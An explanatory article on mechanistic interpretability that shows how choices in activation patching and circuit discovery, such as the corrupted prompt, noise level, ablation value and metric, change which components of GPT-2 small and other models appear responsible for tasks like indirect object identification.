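# How Methodological Choices in Activation Patching and Circuit Discovery Change the Conclusions

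## Activation patching, circuits and the choices an analysis requires

Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is a technique for finding out which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. The experimenter runs the network on one input, stores its internal values (activations), and then writes some of them into a run on a different input. If the output changes, the overwritten part carried something that the output depends on. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network carries out.

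Circuit discovery builds on experiments of this kind. Only some of a large model's parts matter for any one behaviour. A circuit is a set of parts, and the connections among them, that researchers claim is responsible for that behaviour. Finding the early circuits took a great deal of manual work, but algorithms now do much of the searching.

In activation patching, the analyst must choose a second input, what to write into the network, and what counts as a change in the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on such details and worried that earlier results might be highly sensitive to them. If they are, a published circuit depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the model.

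### Inside a transformer language model

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). This vector is the start of what *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

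Attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each moving information from one token's position to another's. Vectors called queries and keys determine where a head attends, meaning how much weight it gives to each earlier token. A third set, the values, determines what it copies from there. An MLP layer transforms only the information already at its own position. GPT-2 small, the model in most of the classic studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 heads. By convention, "head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

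At the end the model converts the stream at the last position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

probability of token *t* = exp(logit of *t*) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable, since *e*² ≈ 7.4. The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer.

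Because a component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, one can redraw the model as a graph. Each head and each MLP is a node, and an edge carries one component's output to one later component. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the factorised view, in which every node has an edge from every earlier node. If the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately, even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges: 31,320 into the heads, 1,014 into the MLPs and 157 into the final logits.

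Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, define a circuit as a subgraph of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. This definition is usable but imprecise. The LessWrong post *how to think about activation patching* gives the example of a model that has learned to follow full stops with capital letters. The model might do this with one neuron that boosts words starting with "A", another for words starting with "B", and so on through the alphabet, and the definition doesn't specify whether these neurons form one circuit or 26.

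### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda illustrate the procedure with a question of fact. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", for which the right answer is "Rome". The experiment then takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt while the experimenter stores the activations of the components under study.
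2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the value stored from the clean run. Everything downstream of that component recomputes as usual.

If the third run moves the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component held information about which landmark the sentence names.

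To compare components one needs a scale, and the usual one normalises the logit difference (here Paris minus Rome) against the two unpatched runs:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the clean run gives "Paris" a logit of 15 and "Rome" 11, a difference of +4. The corrupted run gives 11 and 13, a difference of −2. Patching one head gives 12.5 and 13, a difference of −0.5, so the effect is (−0.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.25. The patched model still answers "Rome", but patching the head closes a quarter of the gap between the corrupted and clean differences. A score of 0 means that the patch left the difference unchanged, and 1 means that it restored the clean difference. Scores can also fall outside that range. If patching another head lowered the difference to −2.6, its effect would be −0.1, which would mean that the head works against the right answer on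 the Eiffel Tower prompt.

The experimenter repeats the patched run for every component of interest, averages the results over many prompt pairs, and looks for the few components that have unusually large effects. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so patching each head separately takes 144 runs per prompt pair.

*how to think about activation patching* treats a model as a large number of circuits, many of which run on any given input. Some detect that the text is English, others that the next word should be a name. Researchers use prompts that differ in only one detail because such prompts activate most of these circuits in the same way, so a patch from one run to the other changes only the circuits that handle the detail. However, a component that detects that a prompt requires a location does the same thing for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so it will score near zero even if the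 model could not answer without it. A patching score therefore measures how much a component contributes to the difference between two prompts, which may be much less than it contributes to the task.

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks.

### Nodes, edges and paths

The patch in the Eiffel Tower example replaces a component's whole output, which is called node patching. Every later component then receives the altered value, so the measured effect combines what the component contributes to the answer directly with what it contributes through other heads and MLPs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two arrangements that node patching cannot distinguish. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the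 other, A affects the output directly while B reads from A and boosts or cancels the signal.

Edge patching separates a component's direct effect from its indirect effects, because only one chosen recipient gets the altered value and the rest of the model receives the original. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses it on GPT-2 small. The model reads "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit year above 32. The corrupted version changes 1732 to 1701. The researchers patch only the connection from MLP 10 to the logits, so layer 11 still receives MLP 10's ordinary output. Any change in the prediction must therefore come from what MLP 10 adds to the logits directly.

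A path is a chain of edges, and patching a path tests a more specific hypothesis. To measure how much the attention heads of layer 10 contribute through MLP 10, Hanna and colleagues patch two paths at once, because MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11. One path runs from attention 10 to MLP 10 to the logits, and the other runs from attention 10 to MLP 10 to MLP 11 to the logits.

Finer-grained patching requires more computation. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs to patch as nodes and about 32,000 edges, but about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ complete paths from input to output. At each of the 12 layers, a path can pass through any one of 12 heads or skip them, and then pass through the MLP or skip it. That gives 26 options per layer and 26¹² paths in all, even without distinguishing queries from keys and values. Miller and colleagues leave experiments on complete paths out of their study because the number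 of paths grows exponentially with depth. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream at a given layer and position, then patching finer components, and finally using path patching to test which of the remaining components interact.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and a plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues named the task indirect object identification, or IOI. It appealed to them because a short algorithm solves it: list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

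They generated sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 first names. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. On a single prompt, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives probability to words other than the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) runs the same task on the same model and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 99.3% counts only whether the right name ranks above the wrong one, even if another word ranks above both.

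For the corrupted input, Wang and colleagues kept each template but filled it with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and none stands out as the indirect object. They then searched backwards from the logits using a procedure they called path patching, which takes four passes through the model. The first two store activations on the original and corrupted sentences. The third runs the original sentence with every attention head frozen at its original value, except for one sender head, which takes its corrupted value. The MLPs recompute, and the experimenters record the resulting input to a chosen receiver, such as the logits or the query input of a later head. The fourth pass runs the original sentence with only the receiver's input changed to the recorded value. A large fall in the logit difference means that the route from sender to receiver matters. Freezing the other heads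 blocks indirect routes through them, but routes through MLPs stay open.

The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
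| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Give the same signal by another route, attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
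| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little by default; take over when the name movers are out of action |

The evidence is stronger for some classes than for others. Wang and colleagues identified the name movers first, because these heads act on the logits directly. On average, they give the indirect object an attention weight of 0.59. To test whether the heads copy names in general, the team took the residual stream at a name token, passed it through a head's value and output weights as though the head attended only to that token, and checked which tokens had the highest logits. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time for the three name movers, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers pass the same test with the sign reversed. It is unclear why a model would have heads that lower the logit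 of its own answer, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they reduce the model's confidence and so limit the loss when it is wrong.

The S-inhibition heads turned up when the team asked what shapes the name movers' queries. They carry two signals, one about which name occurs twice and one about where its first occurrence stands. By patching in activations from sentences with one signal reversed or scrambled, Wang and colleagues could weigh the two, and found that the logit difference comes to roughly

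2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where each signal counts as +1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal as 0 when scrambled. With both intact the formula gives 3.30, against a measured 3.55; with both reversed, −3.30 against −3.16. Position matters more than identity, in other words. The model mostly locates the name to avoid by pointing at it.

That pointer comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. An induction head normally continues repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier, the head attends from a second A to B and promotes B as the next token. It relies on a previous token head, which records at B that A came before it. The induction heads in the IOI circuit have this usual attention pattern, but the S-inhibition heads use their output as a position marker, and Wang and colleagues did not work out how. They label three of the duplicate token and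 induction heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) "fuzzy" because their attention patterns are diffuse.

The team did not expect to find the backup name movers. To check for any name movers they had missed, they ablated all three known ones together, replacing the heads' outputs with averages over the three-name sentences to remove information. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. One of the negative name movers, 10.7, switched to supporting the right answer. The team kept the eight unassigned heads whose effect passed 2%, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. They guess that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. An experimenter who patches heads one at a time in an intact model will therefore see a different set of important heads from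 one who first removes the name movers.

The circuit includes only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLPs in the main experiments. A preliminary check showed that the model could still do the task without any one MLP other than the first, but not when all the later MLPs were removed together. The MLPs therefore contribute something to the task that is missing from the 26-head circuit.

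### Other standard tasks

Three more tasks recur in the literature. In the greater-than task, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, the model must complete a span of years with a year later than the first. In the docstring task, which Zhang and Nanda include among their test cases, the model writes the documentation of a Python function and must supply the name of the next argument. In subject-verb agreement, the model must produce a verb that matches its subject in number, often with a distracting noun between them, as in "The curtains near the scaffold", where the correct verb is "are", not "is".

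Subject-verb agreement has become a common test task in 2026, but papers set it up differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares only the logits of "is" and "are". *Beyond Patching* (2026) sums probability over about 1,100 pairs of singular and plural verbs and uses sentences of 14 syntactic types. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) looks for its circuit in sentences with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, and tests other constructions only afterwards. All three corrupt a sentence by switching the subject between singular and plural.

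### The choices in order

Procedures vary even on shared tasks. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two used the same method. An analyst looking for a circuit faces roughly these decisions, in this order.

| Choice | Typical options | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Unit to patch | Layer, head or neuron; node, edge or path | How finely the result can locate a behaviour |
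| Corrupted prompt | Change one name, change all names, add noise to the input | Which difference between inputs the experiment can trace |
| Replacement value | Zeros, a mean, a value from another input, a learned value | Which information disappears and which stays |
| Direction | Corrupted into clean, or clean into corrupted | Whether the test concerns necessity or sufficiency |
| Metric | Logit difference, probability, KL divergence (a distance between whole output distributions) | Which changes in the output count as an effect |
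| Scoring method | Patch edges one by one, as the ACDC algorithm does, or approximate, as attribution patching does | How each edge gets its rank |
| Pruning threshold | Any cut-off on the score | How many edges the circuit keeps |
| Final test | Ablate everything outside the circuit, or restore only the circuit | What it means for the circuit to reproduce the model |
| Sample | Number of prompts, their wording, the random seed | How far the result extends beyond the prompts at hand |

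## Choosing the corrupted prompt

A patching score reflects only what differs between the two prompts, so the corrupted prompt determines which components an experiment can find. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) write in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the point with "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" shows where the model stores the prompt's language, but it may not affect the parts that recall facts, since they could work the same way in both languages. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that handle the landmark and recall its location. To find the parts that select which fact to recall, one could keep the landmark and patch between a prompt that asks for its city and one that asks for its country.

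In GPT-style models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. If the clean and corrupted prompts first differ at the tenth token, their activations at the first nine are therefore identical, and patching those activations has no effect.

### Three corruptions of one sentence

The IOI sentence "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" has three names in it. The usual labels are S1 for the first "John", IO for "Mary" and S2 for the second "John". Researchers have corrupted the sentence in at least these three ways:

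| Names replaced | Corrupted sentence | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2, by the indirect object | When John and Mary went to the office, Mary gave a book to | Which name occurs twice, and so the right answer | The whole first clause; the fact that one name occurs twice |
| S1 and IO, by unrelated names | When Alice and Bob went to the office, John gave a book to | Both names in the first clause; no name occurs twice | The positions of the names; the whole second clause |
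| All three, by unrelated names | When Alice and Bob went to the office, Carol gave a book to | Every name; no name occurs twice | The positions of the names; all the other words |

If only S2 is replaced, the corrupted sentence is still an IOI sentence, but its right answer is "John". The model can run the same algorithm on both prompts, so a component that detects only that some name is repeated would behave identically in both runs, and patching would not reveal it. With three random names, no name is repeated and the algorithm does not apply. For this reason, *how to think about activation patching* recommends thinking in terms of a corrupted prompt with random names.

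But the wider change brings in other components. The background processes that the post lists for IOI include a tendency to copy any name already in the text, because a name that has appeared is far more likely to come next than an unseen one. Replacing S2 holds that tendency fixed, because the clean and corrupted sentences both contain "John" and "Mary". In the other two corrupted sentences "Mary" is missing, so a head that copies names indiscriminately can help restore the logit for "Mary".

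With the symmetric pair, a patch can also score 0.5 without supplying any information about the right name. If the logit difference is +3.5 on the clean sentence and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a patch that only removes the model's preference between the names brings the difference to 0, and the normalised effect is (0 + 3.5) / 7 = 0.5.

A smaller variation can matter just as much. Heimersheim and Nanda include a version that reverses the order of the names as well: "When Mary and John went to the office, Mary gave a book to". The right answer is again "John", but it now comes second in the first clause, as "Mary" did in the original. Patching with this pair therefore traces the identity of the indirect object rather than its position.

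The formula that Wang and colleagues fitted for the four S-inhibition heads (2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal) gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose we copy those heads' outputs from the original sentence into each corrupted one. If only S2 differs, both signals flip and the logit difference moves by 2 × 3.30 = 6.60, which is the whole gap between the runs, so the heads would score 1.0. If the order differs too, the position signal is the same in both sentences and only the name signal flips. The logit difference then moves by 2 × 0.99 = 1.98, and the same heads would score 0.3.

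### Gaussian noise and token replacement

All of these examples replace words with other words. Zhang and Nanda call this symmetric token replacement when the new tokens are similar in meaning to the old ones and equal in number, so that the corrupted prompt is as natural an input as the clean one. The main alternative, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 in their work on factual recall, keeps the prompt but adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its key tokens. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings, so little of the original embeddings remains.

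Corrupting a prompt with noise removes the need to write a second prompt. But a noised prompt has no correct answer of its own, so the logit difference has no natural wrong answer to subtract, and Zhang and Nanda had to take one from the matching replacement prompt. The method is also sensitive to the amount of noise. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still recover the correct completion when the noise is only slightly below the level Meng and colleagues used.

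Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, averaging over 500 prompts. They corrupted only S2, either by replacing it with the indirect object or by adding noise to its embedding. They then restored the clean output of one attention head at a time, at all positions, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. The table gives the number of heads detected in each class of the published circuit. The totals for duplicate token and induction heads exclude the three heads that Wang and colleagues called fuzzy.

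| Metric | Corruption | Name mover | Duplicate token | S-inhibition | Negative name mover | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Replacement | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logit difference | Noise | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Probability | Replacement | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Probability | Noise | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
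| KL divergence | Replacement | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| KL divergence | Noise | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The two corruptions disagree more under some metrics than others. Under the logit difference, both detect the same seven heads, and noise also detects the duplicate token head 3.0. Under KL divergence, both detect five of the eight heads that at least one of them detects, and under probability, both detect four of nine. Noise misses the S-inhibition head 8.10 and the name mover 9.9 under both KL divergence and probability.

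Every detected head belongs to the published circuit, so by that standard neither method produced a false positive. But all six variants together find only nine of the circuit's 26 heads. Some of the omissions result from choosing S2 as the token to corrupt. The two previous token heads act in the first clause, before the sentences diverge, so the output they pass to the rest of the circuit is the same in both runs.

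### Evidence that noise disrupts the model

One of the nine heads, the duplicate token head 0.10, appears to harm the model's performance under noise when the metric is probability or KL divergence. In the published circuit it helps, by attending from S2 back to S1. Zhang and Nanda examined its attention pattern and found that this behaviour largely disappears under noise. The head is in the first layer, where it receives the noisy embedding directly. Under replacement, it did not appear harmful.

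They suspect that noise takes the model off distribution, meaning that its layers receive inputs unlike any in training. The name movers' attention patterns are further evidence. On clean prompts, these heads give the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58. Replacement preserves this pattern but swaps the roles of the two names, whereas noise splits the attention between them, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on S1.

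The divided attention alone is weak evidence, because a model that cannot read S2 cannot identify the repeated name. Attending to both names would be a sensible response to the missing information. A repair experiment gives stronger evidence. The S-inhibition heads largely determine the name movers' behaviour, so restoring these heads' clean values should restore that behaviour. With replacement, the repair returns the normalised logit difference to 1.04, close to the 1.0 expected from the formula above, and the name movers' attention nearly returns to normal. With noise, the same repair brings the normalised logit difference only to 0.49, and the attention pattern stays disturbed. Zhang and Nanda speculate that the noise also reaches the name movers by other routes, which clean S-inhibition values cannot correct.

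They call this evidence tentative, but noise also gave messier results in two smaller circuits. In the greater-than task, over 300 prompts and with the logit difference as the metric, replacement finds five heads and noise finds eight, with only three in common. Four of the five heads found by replacement also appear in circuits that other researchers had already found for the task using more elaborate methods. Under noise, head 6.1 appears harmful when measured by the logit difference but helpful when measured by probability. In the docstring task, replacement finds four heads at the last position that support the answer, and noise finds seven. Both lists include heads 3.0 and 3.6, which the original docstring study found to move the argument's name directly.

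However, noise doesn't always give flatter peaks than replacement. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction, but the two methods nearly matched for multiplication. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever possible, and the failed repair is a better reason for that than peak sharpness.

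### Which tokens to corrupt

In the S2 experiments every variant missed at least two of the three name movers. Zhang and Nanda then left S2 alone and corrupted S1 and IO, again over 500 sentences, by substituting random names or adding noise. The results changed almost completely:

| Metric | Corruption | Heads that help | Heads that harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | Replacement | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
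| Logit difference | Noise | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Probability | Replacement | 9.9 | none |
| Probability | Noise | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| KL divergence | Replacement | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |
| KL divergence | Noise | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | none |

All three name movers now appear in five of the six variants, and the S-inhibition heads are gone from all of them. (The absence of the negative name movers under probability has to do with the metric, since a probability that is already near zero has no room to fall.)

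The new corrupted sentence explains much of this. It begins "When Alice and Bob went to the office, John" and does not contain "Mary". Restoring a clean S-inhibition head steers the name movers away from the first name, Alice, and towards Bob, which does not raise the "Mary" logit. To raise it, the experimenter has to restore a head whose output already carries that name, which means a name mover. When the experimenter replaces S2 instead, both candidate names are still in the sentence, so redirecting attention is enough to change the answer.

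Under the logit difference, which tokens were corrupted mattered far more than whether they were corrupted with noise or replacement. Switching from replacement to noise at S2 leaves seven of eight detected heads in common. Replacing the other two names instead of S2 leaves three of nine detected heads in common. An analyst who had run only one of these experiments could have concluded, depending on which one, that IOI relies on S-inhibition heads with one name mover, or on name movers with no S-inhibition.

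Zhang and Nanda advise trying several choices of which token to change, where the task allows it. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt changes only "Peace", the head copies the same word in both runs and patching it has no effect, but if the prompt changes only "Nobel", the head's output differs. Running the two versions separately shows which component depends on which word, which a corrupted prompt made of two random words could not show. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) takes a similar approach to models that count the letters in a word. Its corrupted prompts change the word, the target letter or both, and always change the correct count.

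Heimersheim and Nanda favour such narrow changes for exploration because they reveal what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they favour a wide range of prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly handles. In IOI, corrupted prompts with three random names suit confirmation. A circuit that passes a test in which only S2 varies might still lack the parts that process the first clause.

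### How much noise to add

Researchers who corrupt prompts with noise must also choose how strong to make it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, generated corrupted inputs for GPT-2 small by adding noise to the token embeddings at nine amplitudes, from 0.01 to 5. They searched for circuits automatically, using a fast approximation to edge patching, and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

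The overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2, where some pairs of circuits were much more similar than others. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a circuit depends on the strength of the noise, because changing the amplitude changes whether the method looks for components that carry small deviations in the input or large ones. A threshold could produce the same pattern. Near the amplitude at which noise begins to break the behaviour, some draws would break it and others would not, and the two groups would yield different circuits. The sweep can't distinguish between these explanations, and the approximate scoring adds further variation.

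A circuit found at one noise level may not reappear at another. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing a range of noise levels and reporting how the circuit changes, which would show whether a component matters throughout the range or only in part of it.

### Two counterfactuals for one multiple-choice question

Well-formed prompts can also conflict. Wong and colleagues studied how two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, answer multiple-choice questions with four options. Suppose the right answer is "white" and the list begins "(A) white, (B) grey". Two simple swaps change the correct output from A to B. Swapping the letters gives "(B) white, (A) grey", and swapping the colours gives "(A) grey, (B) white".

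The team restored clean activations at the line break after an option, where the model has just processed it. The corrupted prompt pairs the letters with different texts, so the clean activation of "(A) white" could belong either after the option with the same text or after the option with the same letter. The scores below show how much of the clean answer's logit returned when the team replaced the whole residual stream at each of these places (0 is none, 1 is all).

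| Clean activation goes to the option with | Llama, letters exchanged | Llama, texts exchanged | Qwen, letters exchanged | Qwen, texts exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| the same letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

In Llama, matching by letter restores nearly everything when the corrupted prompt exchanged the letters, but less than a fifth when it exchanged the texts. In Qwen, it restores more when the texts were exchanged. Someone who used only prompts with exchanged letters would conclude that these activations transfer well by letter in both models, while someone who used only prompts with exchanged texts would conclude that the models store the options differently.

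Wong and colleagues suggest that the full activation contains a lot of information about the option's text, and that in Llama this can conflict with the prompt it is patched into. They support this idea with a narrower patch. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether an option is correct, and replaced only the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. Matched by letter, this patch scored 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama under the two kinds of prompt, and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen. Matched by text, it restored almost nothing in either model, and in Llama with the texts exchanged it made the result worse (−0.28). The signal for correctness seems to go with the letter under both kinds of prompt, and the disagreement comes mainly from the rest of the activation. The study covers two fairly small models and one prompt format, so the contrast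 between Llama and Qwen may not hold for other models in their families.

A third prompt can help show what a patch carries. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studies models that infer a rule from examples in the prompt. It repeats each patch with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but uses different tokens. If the patch still restores the answer, the heads must be carrying something that doesn't depend on particular tokens. The study also patches an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit, and it attributes an effect to the circuit only if the original patch outperforms both controls.

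### When no matching prompt exists

Replacement requires a second prompt with the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. This limits which prompts one can study. Zhang and Nanda excluded years that the tokenizer does not split into two pairs of digits. In their arithmetic experiments, they kept the numbers at or below 250 for addition and subtraction because larger integers can break into several tokens. For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs of equal-length prompts from two existing datasets. The results hold for prompts that pass such filters, but a model might treat longer numbers or rarer names differently.

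Benchmarks fix the corrupted prompts in advance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition built on MIB, a circuit discovery benchmark that supplies a fixed counterfactual for every input. This lets entrants compare their methods on equal terms, but the ranking could differ with other counterfactuals.

Some data already come in pairs. Reward models, which score a language model's answers, learn from pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying these models, uses the preferred response as the clean input and the other as the corrupted one.

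Zhang and Nanda accept Gaussian noise as a fallback when tokens do not align or no analogous token exists. For inputs with no contrasting counterpart, *reward-lens* offers zero ablation, which needs no corrupted prompt because it overwrites the activation with zeros. According to its documentation, zero ablation puts the model off distribution by construction, a weakness it shares with Gaussian noise.

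## Choosing what replaces an activation: zeros, means, resampled or learned values

An analyst can replace an activation with zeros or with other values. The replacement value determines which information is lost, and it can also add new information. In the table below, A(x) is a component's activation on prompt x, and x′ is another prompt.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What it removes | What it keeps |
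|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything, including what is the same on every prompt | Nothing |
| Mean | average of A(x′) over many prompts x′ | What varies from prompt to prompt | What is constant across the prompts |
| Resample | A(x′) for one other prompt x′ | What differs between x and x′ | What x and x′ have in common |
| Optimal | the constant a that minimises the average of loss(output with A set to a, intact output) | What varies from prompt to prompt | Whatever constant disturbs the output least |

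The learned constant in the last row comes from *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024). The paper uses "resample" only when x′ is an unrelated prompt from the same task, and "counterfactual ablation" when x′ is a corrupted version of x. A corrupted version shares most of its words with the original, so its activation can still contain information about x.

### A two-number example

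Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 3 on every prompt of the task. The second is 4 on a quarter of the prompts and 0 on the rest. If the second number is above 2, later layers subtract 2 from it and add the result to the first number. Otherwise they output the first number unchanged. The intact model therefore outputs 5 on a quarter of the prompts and 3 on the others. The table compares the ablations by their average squared error against these outputs.

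| Ablation | Value written | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | 0 | 13 |
| Resample | (3, 4) in a quarter of runs, otherwise (3, 0) | 5 or 3 | 1.5 |
| Mean | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| Optimal | (3, 2.5), among other solutions | 3.5 | 0.75 |

Zero ablation does by far the most damage because it also removes the constant 3. A component that supplied only that constant would look important under zero ablation and useless under the other three methods. Those three all remove the information about which prompts belong to the special quarter, but resampling produces twice the error of the best constant because it sometimes writes a 4 where there should be a 0, which is a larger error than an intermediate value would cause. However, the component never produces the mean or the optimal value.

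### An edge that belongs to one circuit and not the other

Even when the algorithm is fully known, the correct circuit can depend on how constants are treated. Miller and colleagues show this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Their main example is X-Proportion, a model that outputs, at each position, the proportion of previous characters that are "x". It has two layers with one head each but does not use the first attention layer or the second MLP, which leaves the edges between the input, MLP 0, head 1.0 and the output.

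The edge in question runs from the input to head 1.0. The program shows that the model uses only one thing from this edge, the encoding of each token's position. The third token is third in every string, so resample ablation overwrites its position with the same position. The output doesn't change, and the edge stays out of the circuit. Zero ablation erases the position, the computation fails, and the edge has to go in. (Mean ablation agrees with resampling here if the analyst averages each position separately. A single average over all positions would erase the information too.)

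Conmy and colleagues, who developed the ACDC search algorithm, had included this edge in their "ground truth" circuit, as zero ablation requires. They then tested ACDC and two other algorithms, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, all of which used or approximated resample ablation. None fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit that resample ablation requires, all three recovered it perfectly. The algorithms had fallen short in the original comparison because the "ground truth" was based on a different ablation from the one they used or approximated.

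Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task," and they apply the same reasoning to IOI. Zero ablation suits an analyst who wants the circuit to include whatever makes GPT-2 small output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who takes it as given that a name comes next and wants to know how the model picks the right one.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can hurt the model. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false information, which either makes the model treat the prompt like a different one or conflicts with what other components carry, giving later layers a combination that never occurred in training. They argue that a measure of a component's importance should include the harm from deletion and as little as possible of the harm from spoofing.

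Li and Janson's constant gives the lowest expected loss of any replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt. Resampling, for example, draws a constant for each run, so its expected loss is an average over constants, none of which has a lower expected loss than the best one. Real networks have no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

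They ablated the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on IOI in six ways and measured how much each ablation changed the model's output.

| Ablation | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample, unrelated prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
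| Mean over task prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

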